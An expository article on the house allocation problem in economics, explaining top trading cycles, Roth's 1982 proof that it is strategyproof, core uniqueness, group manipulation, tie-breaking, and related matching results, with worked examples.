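# Strategyproof house allocation: Roth's 1982 theorem and the turn to envy-freeness

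## What is the house allocation problem, and what makes an assignment good?

The house allocation problem is how to give each of several people one indivisible thing without using money. Economists call the people agents and the things houses, even when the things are dormitory rooms, offices or parking spaces. Pycia and Ünver (2017) trace the word "house" to a 1974 paper by the game theorists Lloyd Shapley and Herbert Scarf. Each agent wants exactly one house, and agents may disagree about which house is best. An authority such as a housing office usually has to ask agents what they want before assigning the houses, and agents may lie if doing so gets them a better house. The best-known result on this point concerns agents who already own houses. In *Incentive Compatibility in a Market with Indivisible Goods*, Roth (1982) proved that no owner can gain by misreporting if the owners trade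 by a method called top trading cycles.

There are n agents and m houses, with m ≥ n so that everyone can have one. An assignment μ gives each agent i a house μ(i), and no two agents get the same house. When m = n, every house is taken and there are n! possible assignments, which is 6 for three agents and 3,628,800 for ten. When m > n, some houses, called spare houses, stay empty. A rule is a procedure that turns the agents' reported preferences into an assignment or a lottery over assignments.

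Universities face the problem when they assign dormitory rooms, as do employers assigning offices and public authorities assigning subsidised housing. Sönmez and Ünver (2011), in *Matching, Allocation, and Exchange of Discrete Resources*, give organs from deceased donors as another example.

Elsewhere in the economy, prices would settle such matters, because an agent who badly wants the corner room could show it by paying more. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Efficient Allocation of Individuals to Positions*, describe money as the traditional prerequisite for an efficient outcome when nobody knows the agents' preferences beforehand. In many of these settings, however, prices would raise legal and ethical objections, according to the Nobel Prize Committee's *Alvin E. Roth and Lloyd S. Shapley* (2012). Hylland and Zeckhauser concede that excluding money is debatable, since some people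 would be happy to let wealthy students pay for better dormitories, but they take society's decision against money as given and ask what is still possible without it.

### Who owns the houses at the start

Two papers of the 1970s founded the theory, and they start from opposite assumptions about ownership.

In Shapley and Scarf's model, each agent arrives with a house, called an endowment. Roth and Postlewaite (1977), in *Weak versus Strong Domination in a Market with Indivisible Goods*, describe the model as having n traders, each of whom owns one good, has no use for a second, and can rank all the goods on the market. An assignment reshuffles the endowments among the traders. A house changes hands only if both owners consent, as Osborne and Rubinstein (2020) explain in *A market*.

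In Hylland and Zeckhauser's model, nobody owns the houses, and an authority may assign them as it sees fit. They use the terms "individuals" and "jobs", and a job can have several places, as a dormitory has many beds. With one place per job, their model is the one defined above with m = n. They assume that agents care only about their own house, so the model excludes a student who mainly wants to live near friends, unless the authority can treat the friends as a single unit. They also assume that houses have no preferences over their occupants, which distinguishes the problem from matching husbands with wives or students with colleges.

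Many economists reserve "house allocation problem" for Hylland and Zeckhauser's case and call Shapley and Scarf's a "housing market". Cho (2016), in *Indivisible Goods Allocation*, uses the clearer labels "common ownership" and "private ownership". Dormitories often mix the two, because some students already have rooms and newcomers do not. Ekici (2011) counts this mixture as a third variant.

### Rankings and numbers

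An agent strictly prefers house a to house b, written a ≻ b, if they would rather have a. They weakly prefer a to b, written a ≽ b, if they like a at least as much as b. Weak preference allows indifference; for example, a student might like two identical rooms on the same corridor equally. An agent's preferences are strict if their ranking has no ties.

Much of the theory assumes strict preferences because ties complicate even simple cases. Suppose agent 1 likes a and b equally and chooses first, while agent 2 prefers a. If agent 1 takes a because it comes first in the alphabet, agent 2 has to take b, although a swap would help agent 2 and leave agent 1 no worse off. Hylland and Zeckhauser warn that letting agents choose in turn requires a more complicated procedure when ties are possible. Roth lets agents report ties but breaks them by a fixed method, such as alphabetical order, before trading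 starts.

A ranking does not show how strongly an agent prefers one house to another. Hylland and Zeckhauser therefore ask each agent to assign numerical values to the houses, on a scale where a lottery is worth its average value and the zero point and unit are arbitrary. In their example, two agents value houses a, b and c at 100, 10 and 0, and a third values them at 100, 80 and 0. All three rank the houses identically, so a rule that uses only rankings and treats identical reports identically must give each agent a one-third chance of each house. The average values are then 36⅔, 36⅔ and 60. If the third agent instead gets b for certain and the other two toss a coin for a, with the loser getting c, the averages rise to 50, 50 and 80. All three agents are therefore better off before the coin is tossed.

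No rule that uses only rankings could find that improvement, since rankings don't show which agent would settle for b. Finding it requires a questionnaire that asks for numbers, which are harder to give than rankings. Hylland and Zeckhauser expect that some people will not bother to work out accurate numbers and may lump together everything below their top three, though they think the loss would be small. Shapley and Scarf's model and Roth's theorem need only rankings.

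### Three tests of an assignment

Take three agents and three houses. Agents 1 and 2 both rank the houses a, b, c, and agent 3 ranks them b, a, c. The six possible assignments are these:

| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Pareto efficient? | Who envies whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | b | c | yes | 2 envies 1; 3 envies 1 and 2 |
| a | c | b | yes | 2 envies 1 and 3 |
| b | a | c | yes | 1 envies 2; 3 envies 1 and 2 |
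| b | c | a | no | 1 envies 3; 2 envies 1 and 3; 3 envies 1 |
| c | a | b | yes | 1 envies 2 and 3 |
| c | b | a | no | 1 envies 2 and 3; 2 envies 3; 3 envies 2 |

An assignment is Pareto efficient if no other assignment makes some agent better off without making another worse off. The assignment in the fourth row is not efficient, because agent 1 has b but prefers a, and agent 3 has a but prefers b, so both would gain from a swap. Four of the six assignments are efficient, but they differ in who gets the best house, so efficiency alone doesn't determine who deserves which house.

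When agents start with endowments, individual rationality requires that μ(i) be at least as good for agent i as the house they already own. Suppose the agents start with the assignment in the bottom row of the table, so agent 1 owns c, agent 2 owns b and agent 3 owns a. Agents 2 and 3 will each accept only a or b, which leaves agent 1 with c, the house everybody ranks last. Only the last two rows are therefore individually rational, and of these only the fifth, in which agents 2 and 3 swap houses, is efficient. It is also the only assignment in the core, the set of assignments that no group of owners could improve on by trading their endowments among themselves. Private ownership thus rules out the other three efficient assignments, all of which would give agent 1 a better house.

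An assignment is envy-free if no agent prefers another agent's house to their own. Shende and Purohit (2020), in *Strategy-proof and Envy-free Mechanisms for House Allocation*, credit the economist Duncan Foley with introducing the idea in 1967. No row in the example is envy-free. There are exactly as many houses as agents, so somebody always holds a, and agents 1 and 2 both want it most. The top row would be envy-free if agent 2 ranked b first and agent 3 ranked c first, since every agent would then have their favourite.

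Envy and inefficiency are closely related. In both inefficient rows of the table, the last column shows two agents who envy each other. More generally, when m = n and preferences are strict, an assignment is Pareto efficient exactly when it has no cycle of envy, in which each agent envies the next and the last envies the first. Agents in such a cycle could all gain if each took the next agent's house, a fact that Cho uses in a proof about efficient assignments. One-way envy, such as agent 2's envy of agent 1 in the top row, is compatible with efficiency.

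A lottery is envy-free if no agent prefers another agent's chances of getting each house to their own. If the authority draws one of the six rows at random, each agent has a one-third chance of each house, so the lottery is envy-free. But the draw doesn't depend on the agents' preferences, and a third of the time it selects an inefficient row.

### Why truthful reports matter

Strategyproofness is a property of a rule. Write φᵢ(≻ᵢ, ≻₋ᵢ) for the house that the rule φ gives agent i when i reports the ranking ≻ᵢ and the other agents report ≻₋ᵢ. The rule is strategyproof if, for every agent i with true ranking ≻ᵢ, every false ranking ≻ᵢ′ and every set of reports by the others,

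φᵢ(≻ᵢ, ≻₋ᵢ) ≽ᵢ φᵢ(≻ᵢ′, ≻₋ᵢ).

In words, reporting truthfully is always at least as good for agent i as any other report. Serial dictatorship, in which agents choose in a fixed order, satisfies this condition. An agent's report doesn't affect which houses remain when their turn comes, and a true report gets them the best of those houses.

The following rule fails. Agents have priority in the order 1, 2, 3. In round one, each house goes to the highest-priority agent who ranks it first. In round two, each remaining house goes to the highest-priority remaining agent who ranks it second, and so on down the lists. Suppose the agents honestly report the preferences in the table. Agents 1 and 2 both rank a first, so agent 1 gets it in round one, and agent 3 gets b. Agent 2's second choice, b, is now taken, so agent 2 ends up with c.

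Suppose agent 2 reports b, a, c instead. Agent 1 still gets a. Agents 2 and 3 now compete for b in round one, and agent 2 wins on priority. By lying, agent 2 gets their second choice instead of their last, and agent 3 drops from their first choice to their last.

With honest reports, the rule gives two of the three agents their first choice, whereas serial dictatorship in the same order gives only agent 1 theirs. The rule's weakness is that agent 2's best report depends on what the others report. If agent 1 had ranked b first and agent 3 had ranked a first, the same lie would have given agent 2 house c instead of a.

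Wrong guesses about other agents' preferences can also make the assignment inefficient. Suppose agents 2 and 3 have the same preferences as before, but agent 1 really wants c and the others don't know it. Agent 2 expects to lose a to agent 1, so it lists b first. Agent 3 expects agent 2 to take b, so it lists a first. All three agents get the first house on their reported lists, so the assignment looks perfect judging by the reports, but agents 2 and 3 would both rather swap. If all three had reported honestly, each would have received their true favourite.

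Hylland and Zeckhauser remark that false reports would not matter if a rule always produced assignments that were efficient by the agents' true preferences. They want a rule under which each agent's best report depends only on that agent's own preferences. Sönmez and Ünver point out that, under such a rule, agents need not guess what others will report. They add that a rule open to manipulation is unfair because it disadvantages people who are not sophisticated enough to manipulate it successfully.

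Harvard College ran into the problem in 1977. In the previous two years, its procedure for placing freshmen in upperclass residence halls had given relatively few of them their first choice. The College believed that students cared much more about the difference between their first and second choices than about the difference between their second and third, so it switched to a rule like the one above, with priority drawn by lot. A student whose favourite hall was popular could now do better by listing a less popular second choice first, giving up a small chance of the favourite for a much larger chance of the other. Hylland and Zeckhauser, who were at Harvard and took up the subject partly because of this case, report that administrators believed many students did so, but give no count.

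Researchers on house allocation first looked for rules that are both efficient and strategyproof. Envy-freeness later became a central aim and remains one in work such as *The Complexity of Minimizing Subsidies in Envy-Free House Allocation* (2026).

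## How do top trading cycles reassign houses?

Top trading cycles is a rule for agents who each own a house and have strict preferences. It works in rounds:

1. Each agent points to the owner of their favourite house among those still in the market. An agent who likes their own house best points to themselves.
2. Wherever the pointing forms a closed loop, called a cycle, each agent in it takes the house of the agent they point to. An agent who points to themselves is a cycle of one and keeps their house.
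3. The agents in cycles leave the market with their new houses. If anyone remains, the next round begins at step 1.

The agents need not meet, because a housing office that has their rankings can work out every round itself.

Shapley and Scarf published the procedure in 1974, in *On Cores and Indivisibility*, and credited it to the mathematician David Gale. They had already proved by a harder method that the core is never empty. Sobel (2009) explains in *ReGale* that they showed the market is "balanced", a technical condition on what groups of agents can achieve by themselves, and then applied a general theorem of Scarf's. In *My introduction to top-trading cycles*, Scarf (2009) recalls wanting an example that only this theorem could handle. After Scarf gave a talk on the result at Berkeley, Gale described top trading cycles to him. Scarf wrote back, with mock regret, that there was "nothing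 wrong with your argument" (quoted in Klaus 2024, *Characterizing the top trading cycles rule for housing markets with lexicographic preferences*).

### Why there is always a cycle

From any agent, we can follow a path by moving repeatedly to the owner the current agent points to. Everyone points to someone, so the path never stops. There are finitely many agents, so the path must eventually return to an agent already on it, and the agents from that one onwards form a cycle. Two cycles cannot share an agent, because each agent points to only one owner.

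At least one agent therefore leaves in every round, so n agents need at most n rounds. They need all n if they all rank the houses identically. In round one, everyone points to the owner of the best house, who leaves alone with it. The owner of the second-best house does the same in round two, and so on until everyone has left with the house they brought.

Ekici and Yenmez (2026), in *Minimally rational reallocation of objects*, describe a market at the other extreme. Agent 1 ranks agent 2's house first, agent 2 ranks agent 3's first, and so on up to agent n, who ranks agent 1's first. Everyone ranks their own house second. The whole market is one cycle, so everyone gets their favourite house in round one. No smaller trade would help, because the only other individually rational assignment leaves everyone in their own house. But long cycles can be hard to organise. Ekici and Yenmez note that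 logistics make large exchanges undesirable when patients swap kidney donors.

If several cycles form at once, it doesn't matter which trades first. Suppose the housing office postpones one cycle until a later round. The houses its members want are still in the market, because their owners are in the same cycle, so the members keep pointing to one another and eventually make the same trade.

### An example with four owners

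Agent 1 owns house h1, agent 2 owns h2, agent 3 owns h3 and agent 4 owns h4. The rankings run from best to worst.

| Agent | Ranking | Points to in round one | Points to in round two | Gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | h2, h3, h1, h4 | agent 2 | (has left) | h2, first choice |
| 2 | h1, h3, h2, h4 | agent 1 | (has left) | h1, first choice |
| 3 | h1, h4, h3, h2 | agent 1 | agent 4 | h4, second choice |
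| 4 | h2, h3, h4, h1 | agent 2 | agent 3 | h3, second choice |

In round one, agents 1 and 2 point to each other, so they swap houses and leave. Agents 3 and 4 also want those two houses, but nobody points to agent 3 or agent 4. In round two, only h3 and h4 remain. Agent 3 prefers h4 and agent 4 prefers h3, so they swap as well.

All four agents end up better off than they started, but agent 3 envies agent 2, who now has h1, and agent 4 envies agent 1, who now has h2. Agent 1 would have swapped h1 for agent 3's h3 if agent 2 had not owned h2, which agent 1 likes even more.

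Under top trading cycles, agents can envy only those who left in an earlier round, so there is never a cycle of agents in which each envies the next. If an agent prefers another house to the one they got, that house must have left in an earlier round, because otherwise the agent would have pointed to its owner.

### Why the outcome is efficient and in the core

The outcome is Pareto efficient, meaning that nobody can gain without someone else losing. Suppose another assignment makes nobody worse off. The agents who left in round one have their favourite houses, and their preferences are strict, so the other assignment must give them the same houses. The agents who left in round two have their favourites among the remaining houses, so they must also get the same houses, and likewise in every later round. The two assignments are therefore identical.

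Being in the core is a stronger property, because it requires that no group of owners can block the assignment. A group can block it if its members could trade only the houses they started with and make at least one of them better off and none worse off.

Suppose a group tries to block the outcome of top trading cycles, and one of its members left in round one. That member already has their favourite house and will accept no other. The group can supply this house only if the house's original owner is also a member. That owner left in the same cycle and will accept only the house of the next agent in it, so that agent must be a member too, and so on around the cycle. The group must therefore include everyone in the cycle, and they can only repeat the trade they have already made, which uses up all the houses they brought.

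The remaining members of the group can only divide up houses that left in later rounds. The same argument applies to any members who left in round two, then to those who left in round three, and so on until every member is covered, so nobody gains. In the example, agent 3 could get h1 only if agent 1 joined the group. Agent 1 would insist on h2, so agent 2 would have to join too, and agent 2 would insist on h1.

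A single agent also counts as a group, so every outcome in the core is individually rational. Top trading cycles guarantees this directly, because an agent's own house stays in the market until the agent leaves.

### Prices that lead to the same assignment

Shapley and Scarf's agents use no money, but Roth assigns prices to the houses. Houses that leave in the same round have the same price, and houses that leave earlier have higher prices. Each agent then sells their original house and uses the proceeds to buy the best house they can afford.

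In the four-owner example, let h1 and h2 cost 2 each, and h3 and h4 cost 1 each. Agents 1 and 2 have 2 each to spend and can afford any house, so they buy their favourites, h2 and h1 respectively. Agents 3 and 4 have only 1 each, so agent 3 can't afford h1 and buys h4, and agent 4 can't afford h2 and buys h3. Each house has exactly one buyer, and each agent spends what they earned. Prices of 100 and 99 would work equally well, because only their order matters.

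The method works in general because agents who leave in a given round can afford exactly the houses still in the market then. Economists call the result a competitive equilibrium. Sönmez and Ünver define it as an outcome in which each agent's new house costs no more than their original one and no agent can afford a house they like better. They point out that owners might reach such an equilibrium by trading among themselves, without a central office.

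The prices also explain the envy in the example. Agents 3 and 4 envy agents who started with more valuable houses, and the rule does not correct that inequality. A house can have a high price without being popular. An agent who ranks their own house first leaves in round one, so that house gets the top price even if everyone else ranks it last.

### Why the core contains only one assignment

Under the definition of blocking used above, a blocking group can include members who gain nothing, as long as they don't lose. Shapley and Scarf used a stricter definition, under which a group blocks an assignment only if every member ends up better off. Fewer groups can then block, so more assignments remain unblocked. Klaus calls this larger set of assignments the weak core and the smaller set, from the first definition, the strong core. When preferences are strict, many economists call the strong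 core "the core".

Roth and Postlewaite examined the difference using Shapley and Scarf's example with three owners. Agent 1 ranks the houses h3, h2, h1, agent 2 ranks h1 first, and agent 3 ranks them h2, h3, h1. Under top trading cycles, agent 1 takes h3, agent 2 takes h1 and agent 3 takes h2, so everyone gets their favourite.

Suppose that agents 1 and 2 swap instead. Agent 2 gets h1, but agents 1 and 3 have only their second choices, h2 and h3. They would both prefer the three-way trade, but they can't carry it out without agent 2, who owned h2 at the start and gets h1 either way. No group can therefore make all its members better off, so the swap is in the weak core even though it is not Pareto efficient. It is not in the strong core, because all three agents together can block it.

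Roth and Postlewaite argue that the two-way swap would not last. Once agent 1 holds h2, agents 1 and 3 can exchange h2 for h3 without asking agent 2, and both then have their favourite. They call an assignment stable if no group could make all its members better off by trading the houses they have just received. Every market has at least one stable assignment in the weak core, but the example shows that some weak-core assignments are unstable. This instability arises because houses are indivisible. If the agents also had some divisible good that everyone wanted, agents 1 and 3 could give agent 2 a little of it for joining the three-way trade, and all three would gain.

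However, a stable assignment can still be blocked under the first definition. In the four-owner example, suppose agent 1 gets h2, agent 2 gets h3, agent 3 gets h1 and agent 4 keeps h4. This assignment is Pareto efficient, stable and in the weak core, but agents 1 and 2 can block it by swapping their original houses. Agent 1 still gets h2, and agent 2 gets h1, which it prefers to h3. Agent 2 can insist on this swap because it owns the house that agent 1 wants. Of the 24 possible assignments in this example, eight are individually rational, three are in the weak core and one is in the strong core.

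Roth and Postlewaite proved that, with strict preferences, the strong core always contains exactly one assignment, the outcome of top trading cycles. Any other assignment gives some agent a different house, and the first cycle to leave with such an agent in it blocks that assignment. Agents in earlier cycles have the same houses under both assignments, so the other assignment can give this cycle's members only houses that were still in the market when they traded. Top trading cycles gives each member their favourite of those houses. By trading with one another, the members can therefore all do at least as well as under the other assignment, and any member whose house differs does strictly better.

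The same assignment is the only competitive one. The prices of all the houses bought add up to the prices of all the houses sold, and no agent can spend more than they earn, so each agent must spend exactly what they earn. The owners of the most expensive houses therefore exchange them among themselves. These owners can afford any house, so they all get their favourites and trade in the cycles that form in round one. Owners at the next price level can afford everything except the most expensive houses, so they get their favourites among the rest, and so on down the price list. With strict preferences, this gives the outcome of top trading cycles. Sönmez and Ünver contrast this with markets in divisible goods, where the competitive outcomes are generally only part of the core.

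### What goes wrong when agents are indifferent

Ties can leave the strong core empty. Klaus, in *Characterizing general top trading cycles mechanisms*, gives an example due to the economist Jun Wako. Agent 1 ranks the houses h2, h3, h1, and agent 3 ranks them h2, h1, h3. Agent 2 likes h1 and h3 equally and ranks h2 last. Agents 1 and 3 both most want h2, which is agent 2's house, and at least one of them won't get it. Any agent who misses out can offer to swap houses with agent 2. Agent 2 loses nothing by accepting, since h1 and h3 are both top choices, so the pair blocks the assignment.

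Breaking ties by a fixed method before round one still produces a competitive assignment in the weak core, but it may not be Pareto efficient. In an example from Roth and Postlewaite, agent 1 likes h2 and h4 equally and prefers both to h1 and h3. The other three agents have strict preferences:

- agent 2: h1, h3, h2, h4
- agent 3: h1, h2, h4, h3
- agent 4: h1, h3, h4, h2

If the tie-break puts h2 above h4, agents 1 and 2 swap in round one, and agents 3 and 4 swap in round two. Agent 1 then has h2 and agent 3 has h4. If these two exchanged houses, agent 3 would be better off and agent 1 no worse off. But no prices could produce this improved assignment. It moves all four houses around a single cycle, so they would all have to cost the same, and agent 4 would then buy h1 instead of h3.

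## What did Roth prove in 1982, and why does the proof work?

A housing office can run top trading cycles only on the rankings that owners report. If an owner could get a better house by lying, the outcome might be in the core for the reported preferences but outside it for the true ones. Roth proved that, under top trading cycles, "it is a dominant strategy for each player to reveal his true preferences". This makes the rule strategyproof, because telling the truth gets an owner a house at least as good as any lie would, whatever the other owners report. An owner therefore needs to know nothing about the others, who may be lying themselves.

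Roth's proof shows that a realistic trade available to an owner in round one will still be available later, even if the owner first spends several rounds pointing to a popular house they never get. Without that guarantee, it might seem safer to settle for the realistic trade immediately. The rule that Harvard adopted in 1977 gave no such guarantee, and a student who asked for a popular hall first could find their second choice full by the time they were turned down.

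### The three lemmas

The first lemma is that a chain of agents, each pointing to the next, stays in place as long as its last agent remains in the market. In round one of the four-owner example, agent 4 points to agent 2, who points to agent 1. Agent 2 points to agent 1 because h1 is agent 2's favourite remaining house, and it stays the favourite when other houses leave. Agent 2 also can't leave before agent 1, because agents leave only with the house they point to, and h1 leaves only when agent 1 does. So agent 2 keeps pointing to agent 1 as long as agent 1 remains. The same reasoning applies to agent 4, who points to agent 2, and to every earlier agent in a longer chain.

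The second lemma is that an agent's report can't change the cycles that form before that agent leaves. If two runs of the rule differ only in agent i's report, then in round one they differ only in where i points. A cycle without i depends only on where the other agents point, so if i is in no cycle in either run, the same cycles form in both. The same agents then leave, so round two starts with the same agents and houses in both runs. This repeats until i leaves one of the runs, and the round in which i leaves also starts with the same agents and houses in both.

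The third lemma is that an agent who can get a house with some report can also get it by ranking it first. Suppose a lie gets agent i house h in round five, and i now ranks h first instead. By the second lemma, the same cycles form as before while i stays in the market, so h can't leave without i before round five. Agent i always points to h, so i can leave only with h. If i is still there in round five, everyone points where they did under the original lie, so the same cycle forms and i gets h. With ten houses, an agent looking for a profitable lie therefore needs to try only ten reports, one with each house on top, instead of all 3,628,800 rankings.

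### How the lemmas fit together

Suppose agent i leaves in round k if it tells the truth, and in round k′ with house h if it lies. We need to show that i gets a house at least as good as h by telling the truth.

If k′ ≥ k, the agent stays in the market at least as long when they lie as when they tell the truth. By the second lemma, both runs have the same houses at the start of round k. House h is one of them, because in the run with the lie it doesn't leave until round k′. The truthful agent leaves in round k with their favourite of these houses, which is at least as good as h.

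If k′ < k, agent i leaves the market sooner by lying. Let j be the owner of h. In the run with the lie, i points to j in round k′, and a chain leads from j back to i. By the second lemma, the truthful run has the same agents at the start of that round. The chain doesn't depend on i's report, so it exists in the truthful run too. By the first lemma, it stays in place until i leaves, so j and h are still in the market in round k. In that round of the truthful run, i leaves with their favourite remaining house, which is again at least as good as h.

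These two cases cover every possible lie. Roth uses the third lemma to consider only lies that rank h first, though this step isn't strictly necessary.

Any house that leaves before an agent does would have left no matter what that agent reported, and any trade the agent could have made stays open while they wait. In the four-owner example, agent 3 most wants h1. But agents 1 and 2 swap houses in round one whatever agent 3 reports, so agent 3 cannot get h1 with any of the 24 possible rankings. Agent 3 gets h4 with the 12 rankings that put h4 above h3, and keeps h3 with the other 12. If agent 3 gave up on h1 and ranked h3 first, they would lose h4, their second choice. Agent 4 would also be worse off, keeping h4 instead of getting h3.

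Agent 1's position illustrates the other half of the argument. Agent 3 points to agent 1 in round one, so agent 1 could take h3 immediately. Agent 1 can also wait without losing that option, because agent 3 will keep pointing to agent 1 for as long as agent 1 stays.

### A shorter proof

Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas (2022), in *Strategyproofness-Exposing Descriptions of Matching Mechanisms*, found a proof that takes only a few lines. The order in which cycles trade doesn't affect the outcome, so the housing office can make agent i wait while cycles without i trade, until no such cycle is left. The path of pointing from any other remaining agent must then lead to i, since otherwise it would form a cycle without i. So whichever remaining house i points to, a cycle forms and i gets that house. Agent i's report had no effect on which houses remained, and i gets the best of them by reporting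 truthfully.

Gonczarowski and colleagues call the remaining houses the agent's menu. These are the menus in the four-owner example:

| Agent | Cycles that trade without the agent | Menu | Favourite on the menu |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | h1, h2, h3, h4 | h2 |
| 2 | none | h1, h2, h3, h4 | h1 |
| 3 | agents 1 and 2 | h3, h4 | h4 |
| 4 | agents 1 and 2 | h3, h4 | h3 |

Agent 1 could even have h4, through a cycle in which agent 4 takes h2 and agent 2 takes h1. Every strategyproof rule gives each agent their favourite from a menu that depends only on the others' reports, a fact that Gonczarowski and colleagues credit to a 1979 paper by Hammond. But the menu is usually hard to see in the rule's instructions. Roth came to prefer the new proof. In a 2024 survey, he and Morrill adopted it and wrote that it might have helped them explain the rule to school districts.

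### Groups that lie together

Roth's theorem covers only misreports by a single agent. Charles Bird extended it to groups in 1984, proving that top trading cycles is group strategyproof, meaning that no group can misreport together so that some member gains and none loses. In the four-owner example, agent 3 can get h1 if agent 1 agrees to rank h3 first, because the two then swap houses, but agent 1 gets their second choice instead of their first. Bird's theorem doesn't rule out bribes, so agent 3 might still pay agent 1 to lie.

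Bird's theorem is correct, but his proof contained a mistake that Sandholtz and Tai (2024), in *Group incentive compatibility in a market with indivisible goods*, were, to their knowledge, the first to point out. Bird had argued that an agent can get a better house only if someone in an earlier cycle falsely prefers a house from a later cycle. Sandholtz and Tai give a counterexample with four agents, whose rankings matter only as far as shown:

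- agent 1: h2, h1
- agent 2: h3, h2
- agent 3: h1, h4, h3
- agent 4: h3, h4

If everyone is truthful, agents 1, 2 and 3 trade in one cycle and get their favourites, and agent 4 keeps h4. If agent 2 instead ranks h1 first, agents 1 and 2 swap, which leaves agent 3 free to swap with agent 4. Agent 4 then gets their favourite, h3, even though agent 2's lie involved only a house from their own cycle. The lie leaves agent 2 with h1, which they like less than the house they started with.

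The repaired proof shows that if a group lies and one member gains, another member ends up worse off. We can assume that each liar ranks the house they end up with at the top, since a group version of Roth's third lemma shows that this doesn't change the outcome. The member who gains gets a house that would have left in an earlier cycle if everyone had been truthful, so the lies must have broken up at least one earlier cycle. Consider the first cycle they broke up. At least one liar in it must have pointed to a different house, or the cycle would still have formed. All the houses that left before this cycle still go to the same agents, so that liar gets a house that was available when the cycle would have traded. Telling the truth would have got them their favourite of the houses available then, so the lie leaves them worse off.

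Kimura, Mizuno and Mori also proved that no coalition can manipulate the rule, by treating it as a kind of social choice rule.

Strategyproofness is a demanding standard, and much weaker ones barely distinguish between rules. Under one such standard, a rule fails only if an agent can lie to improve the best or the worst outcome they could face. *Obvious Group Manipulations and Top Trading Cycles* (Doi, Ikeda and Nakamura, 2026) shows that a rule meets this standard whenever it is individually rational and never leaves two agents wanting to swap.

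### Reports with ties

Under Roth's fixed tie-breaking, truth-telling remains a dominant strategy even for owners who report ties. Breaking an owner's ties produces a strict ranking that never puts a worse house above a better one. By the theorem, no other report gets the owner a house higher in that ranking, so none gets them a house they like better.

Fixed tie-breaking can still miss improvements. The example in the previous section used four agents, but *Shapley-Scarf Markets with Objective Indifferences* (Sandholtz and Tai, 2025) shows that two are enough. Agent 1 likes both houses equally, while agent 2 wants agent 1's house. If the tie-break puts agent 1's own house first, agent 1 points to themselves and both agents keep their houses. A swap would make agent 2 better off and agent 1 no worse off, and it is the only assignment in the core.

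Neither agent can gain by lying alone, but if agent 1 claims to prefer agent 2's house, the two swap, and agent 2 gains while agent 1 loses nothing. With fixed tie-breaking, the mechanism is therefore neither efficient nor group strategyproof.

Problems arise when agents disagree about which houses are equally good. Sandholtz and Tai proved that if all agents share the same ties, fixed tie-breaking is efficient and group strategyproof and selects a core assignment whenever one exists. Applicants for dormitories at the University of California, Berkeley, for example, rank combinations of housing complex and floor plan, so the form treats rooms of the same type as identical. But some students may care which floor they live on. Combining rooms that students see as different may rule out useful swaps, while separating rooms that some students see as identical may let groups manipulate the outcome.

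If agents' preferences may contain any ties, no rule is both efficient and group strategyproof, according to a 2002 result by Ehlers that Sandholtz and Tai cite. They also cite more complicated trading rules that are efficient and strategyproof for individuals. For some of these rules, Ahmad (2020), in *Group incentive compatibility in the housing market problem with weak preferences*, proved the weaker guarantee that no group can lie in a way that benefits every member.

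### Marriages and roommates

Roth compared the housing market with two problems in which agents must form pairs. In one, the marriage problem, men and women rank one another. A pairing is stable if no man and woman would both rather be with each other than with their partners. As Roth (1982) explains in *The Economics of Matching*, the stable pairings form the core, and David Gale and Lloyd Shapley had shown in 1962 that at least one always exists. But Roth proved that no rule that always selects a stable pairing makes truth-telling a dominant strategy for everyone.

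An example with two men and two women shows the difficulty. Man 1 prefers woman A and man 2 prefers woman B, but woman A prefers man 2 and woman B prefers man 1. Everyone would rather have either partner than stay single. One stable pairing gives both men their favourites, and the other gives both women theirs. If the rule selects the men's favourite pairing, woman A can claim that she would rather stay single than marry man 1. Only the women's favourite pairing is stable under this report, so the rule must select it, and woman A gets man 2. If the rule selects the women's favourite pairing, man 1 can gain by a similar lie.

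Truth-telling can still be a dominant strategy for one side. In Gale and Shapley's procedure, each man proposes to his favourite woman, and each woman keeps the best offer so far and rejects the others. Rejected men then propose to their next choices, and so on until nobody proposes. The men can't gain by lying, but the women sometimes can. The men's incentive to tell the truth is harder to see than an owner's in top trading cycles. Gonczarowski and colleagues proved that no slight change to the usual description would let a man pick from a menu partway through, as an owner can.

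The roommate problem has only one group of agents, and any two of them may share a room. Here the core can be empty. Suppose student 1 ranks the others 2, 3, 4; student 2 ranks them 3, 1, 4; and student 3 ranks them 1, 2, 4. Someone has to share with student 4. If it is student 1, then students 2 and 3 share, but students 1 and 3 would both rather live with each other. The same thing happens if student 2 or student 3 shares with student 4.

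Roth pointed out that the marriage and roommate problems can be seen as housing markets with extra restrictions. If agents may trade only in pairs, the housing market becomes the roommate problem. If each pair must also have one member from each of two groups, it becomes the marriage problem. The marriage problem, the most restricted of the three, has a core, but no strategyproof rule can always reach it. The roommate problem may have no core. The housing market, the least restricted, has a core and a strategyproof rule that reaches it. Roth suspected "some general regularities, as yet unknown" behind these results.

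### The general pattern that Sönmez found

Seventeen years later, Sönmez (1999), in *Strategy-Proofness and Essentially Single-Valued Cores*, supplied much of the missing explanation. In a general model that includes all three problems, Sönmez proved that an efficient, individually rational and strategyproof rule can exist only if agents never care which core assignment they get. For any given preferences, all agents must be indifferent between all the assignments in the core. The rule must also select one of these assignments whenever the core isn't empty. The theorem settles the following cases, all with strict preferences:

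| Problem | Core | Efficient, individually rational and strategyproof rule |
|---|---|---|
| Owners with one house each | always exactly one assignment | top trading cycles |
| Marriage, with at least two men and two women | never empty, but may contain several pairings | none |
| Roommates, with at least four agents | may be empty or contain several pairings | none |
| Owners of whom at least one has several goods | may contain several assignments | none |

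One obstacle in the roommate problem is that the core may be empty. Another is that it may contain two pairings that the students don't regard as equally good, as happens when four students have the same preferences as the two men and two women above.

The proof starts with any core assignment μ. Suppose each agent reports a false ranking that moves their own endowment up to just below the house they get in μ. With these reports, μ is the only efficient and individually rational assignment. In any other individually rational assignment, the agents who trade must all do at least as well as in μ. None of them can do better, because the trading agents could then have blocked μ together. The agents who don't trade keep their endowments, which are no better than their houses in μ. The rule must therefore select μ.

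The agents now switch back to their true rankings one at a time. The first to switch must still get the house they get in μ. If telling the truth got them a worse house, they would gain by lying. If it got them a better one, an agent who truly held the false ranking would gain by reporting this one instead. Efficiency and individual rationality then ensure that the other agents also keep the same houses. Once everyone has switched, the rule still selects μ. If the core contained a second assignment, the same argument would force the rule to select that one too, which is impossible unless every agent is indifferent between the two.

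Top trading cycles is therefore the only possible rule when each owner has one house, as Ma had proved in 1994. This doesn't show that the rule is strategyproof, but Sönmez proved a partial converse that does. The converse also requires that, for every assignment outside the core, some group can block it by trading among themselves for the houses they would get in a core assignment. Roth and Postlewaite had shown that housing markets with strict preferences meet this condition.

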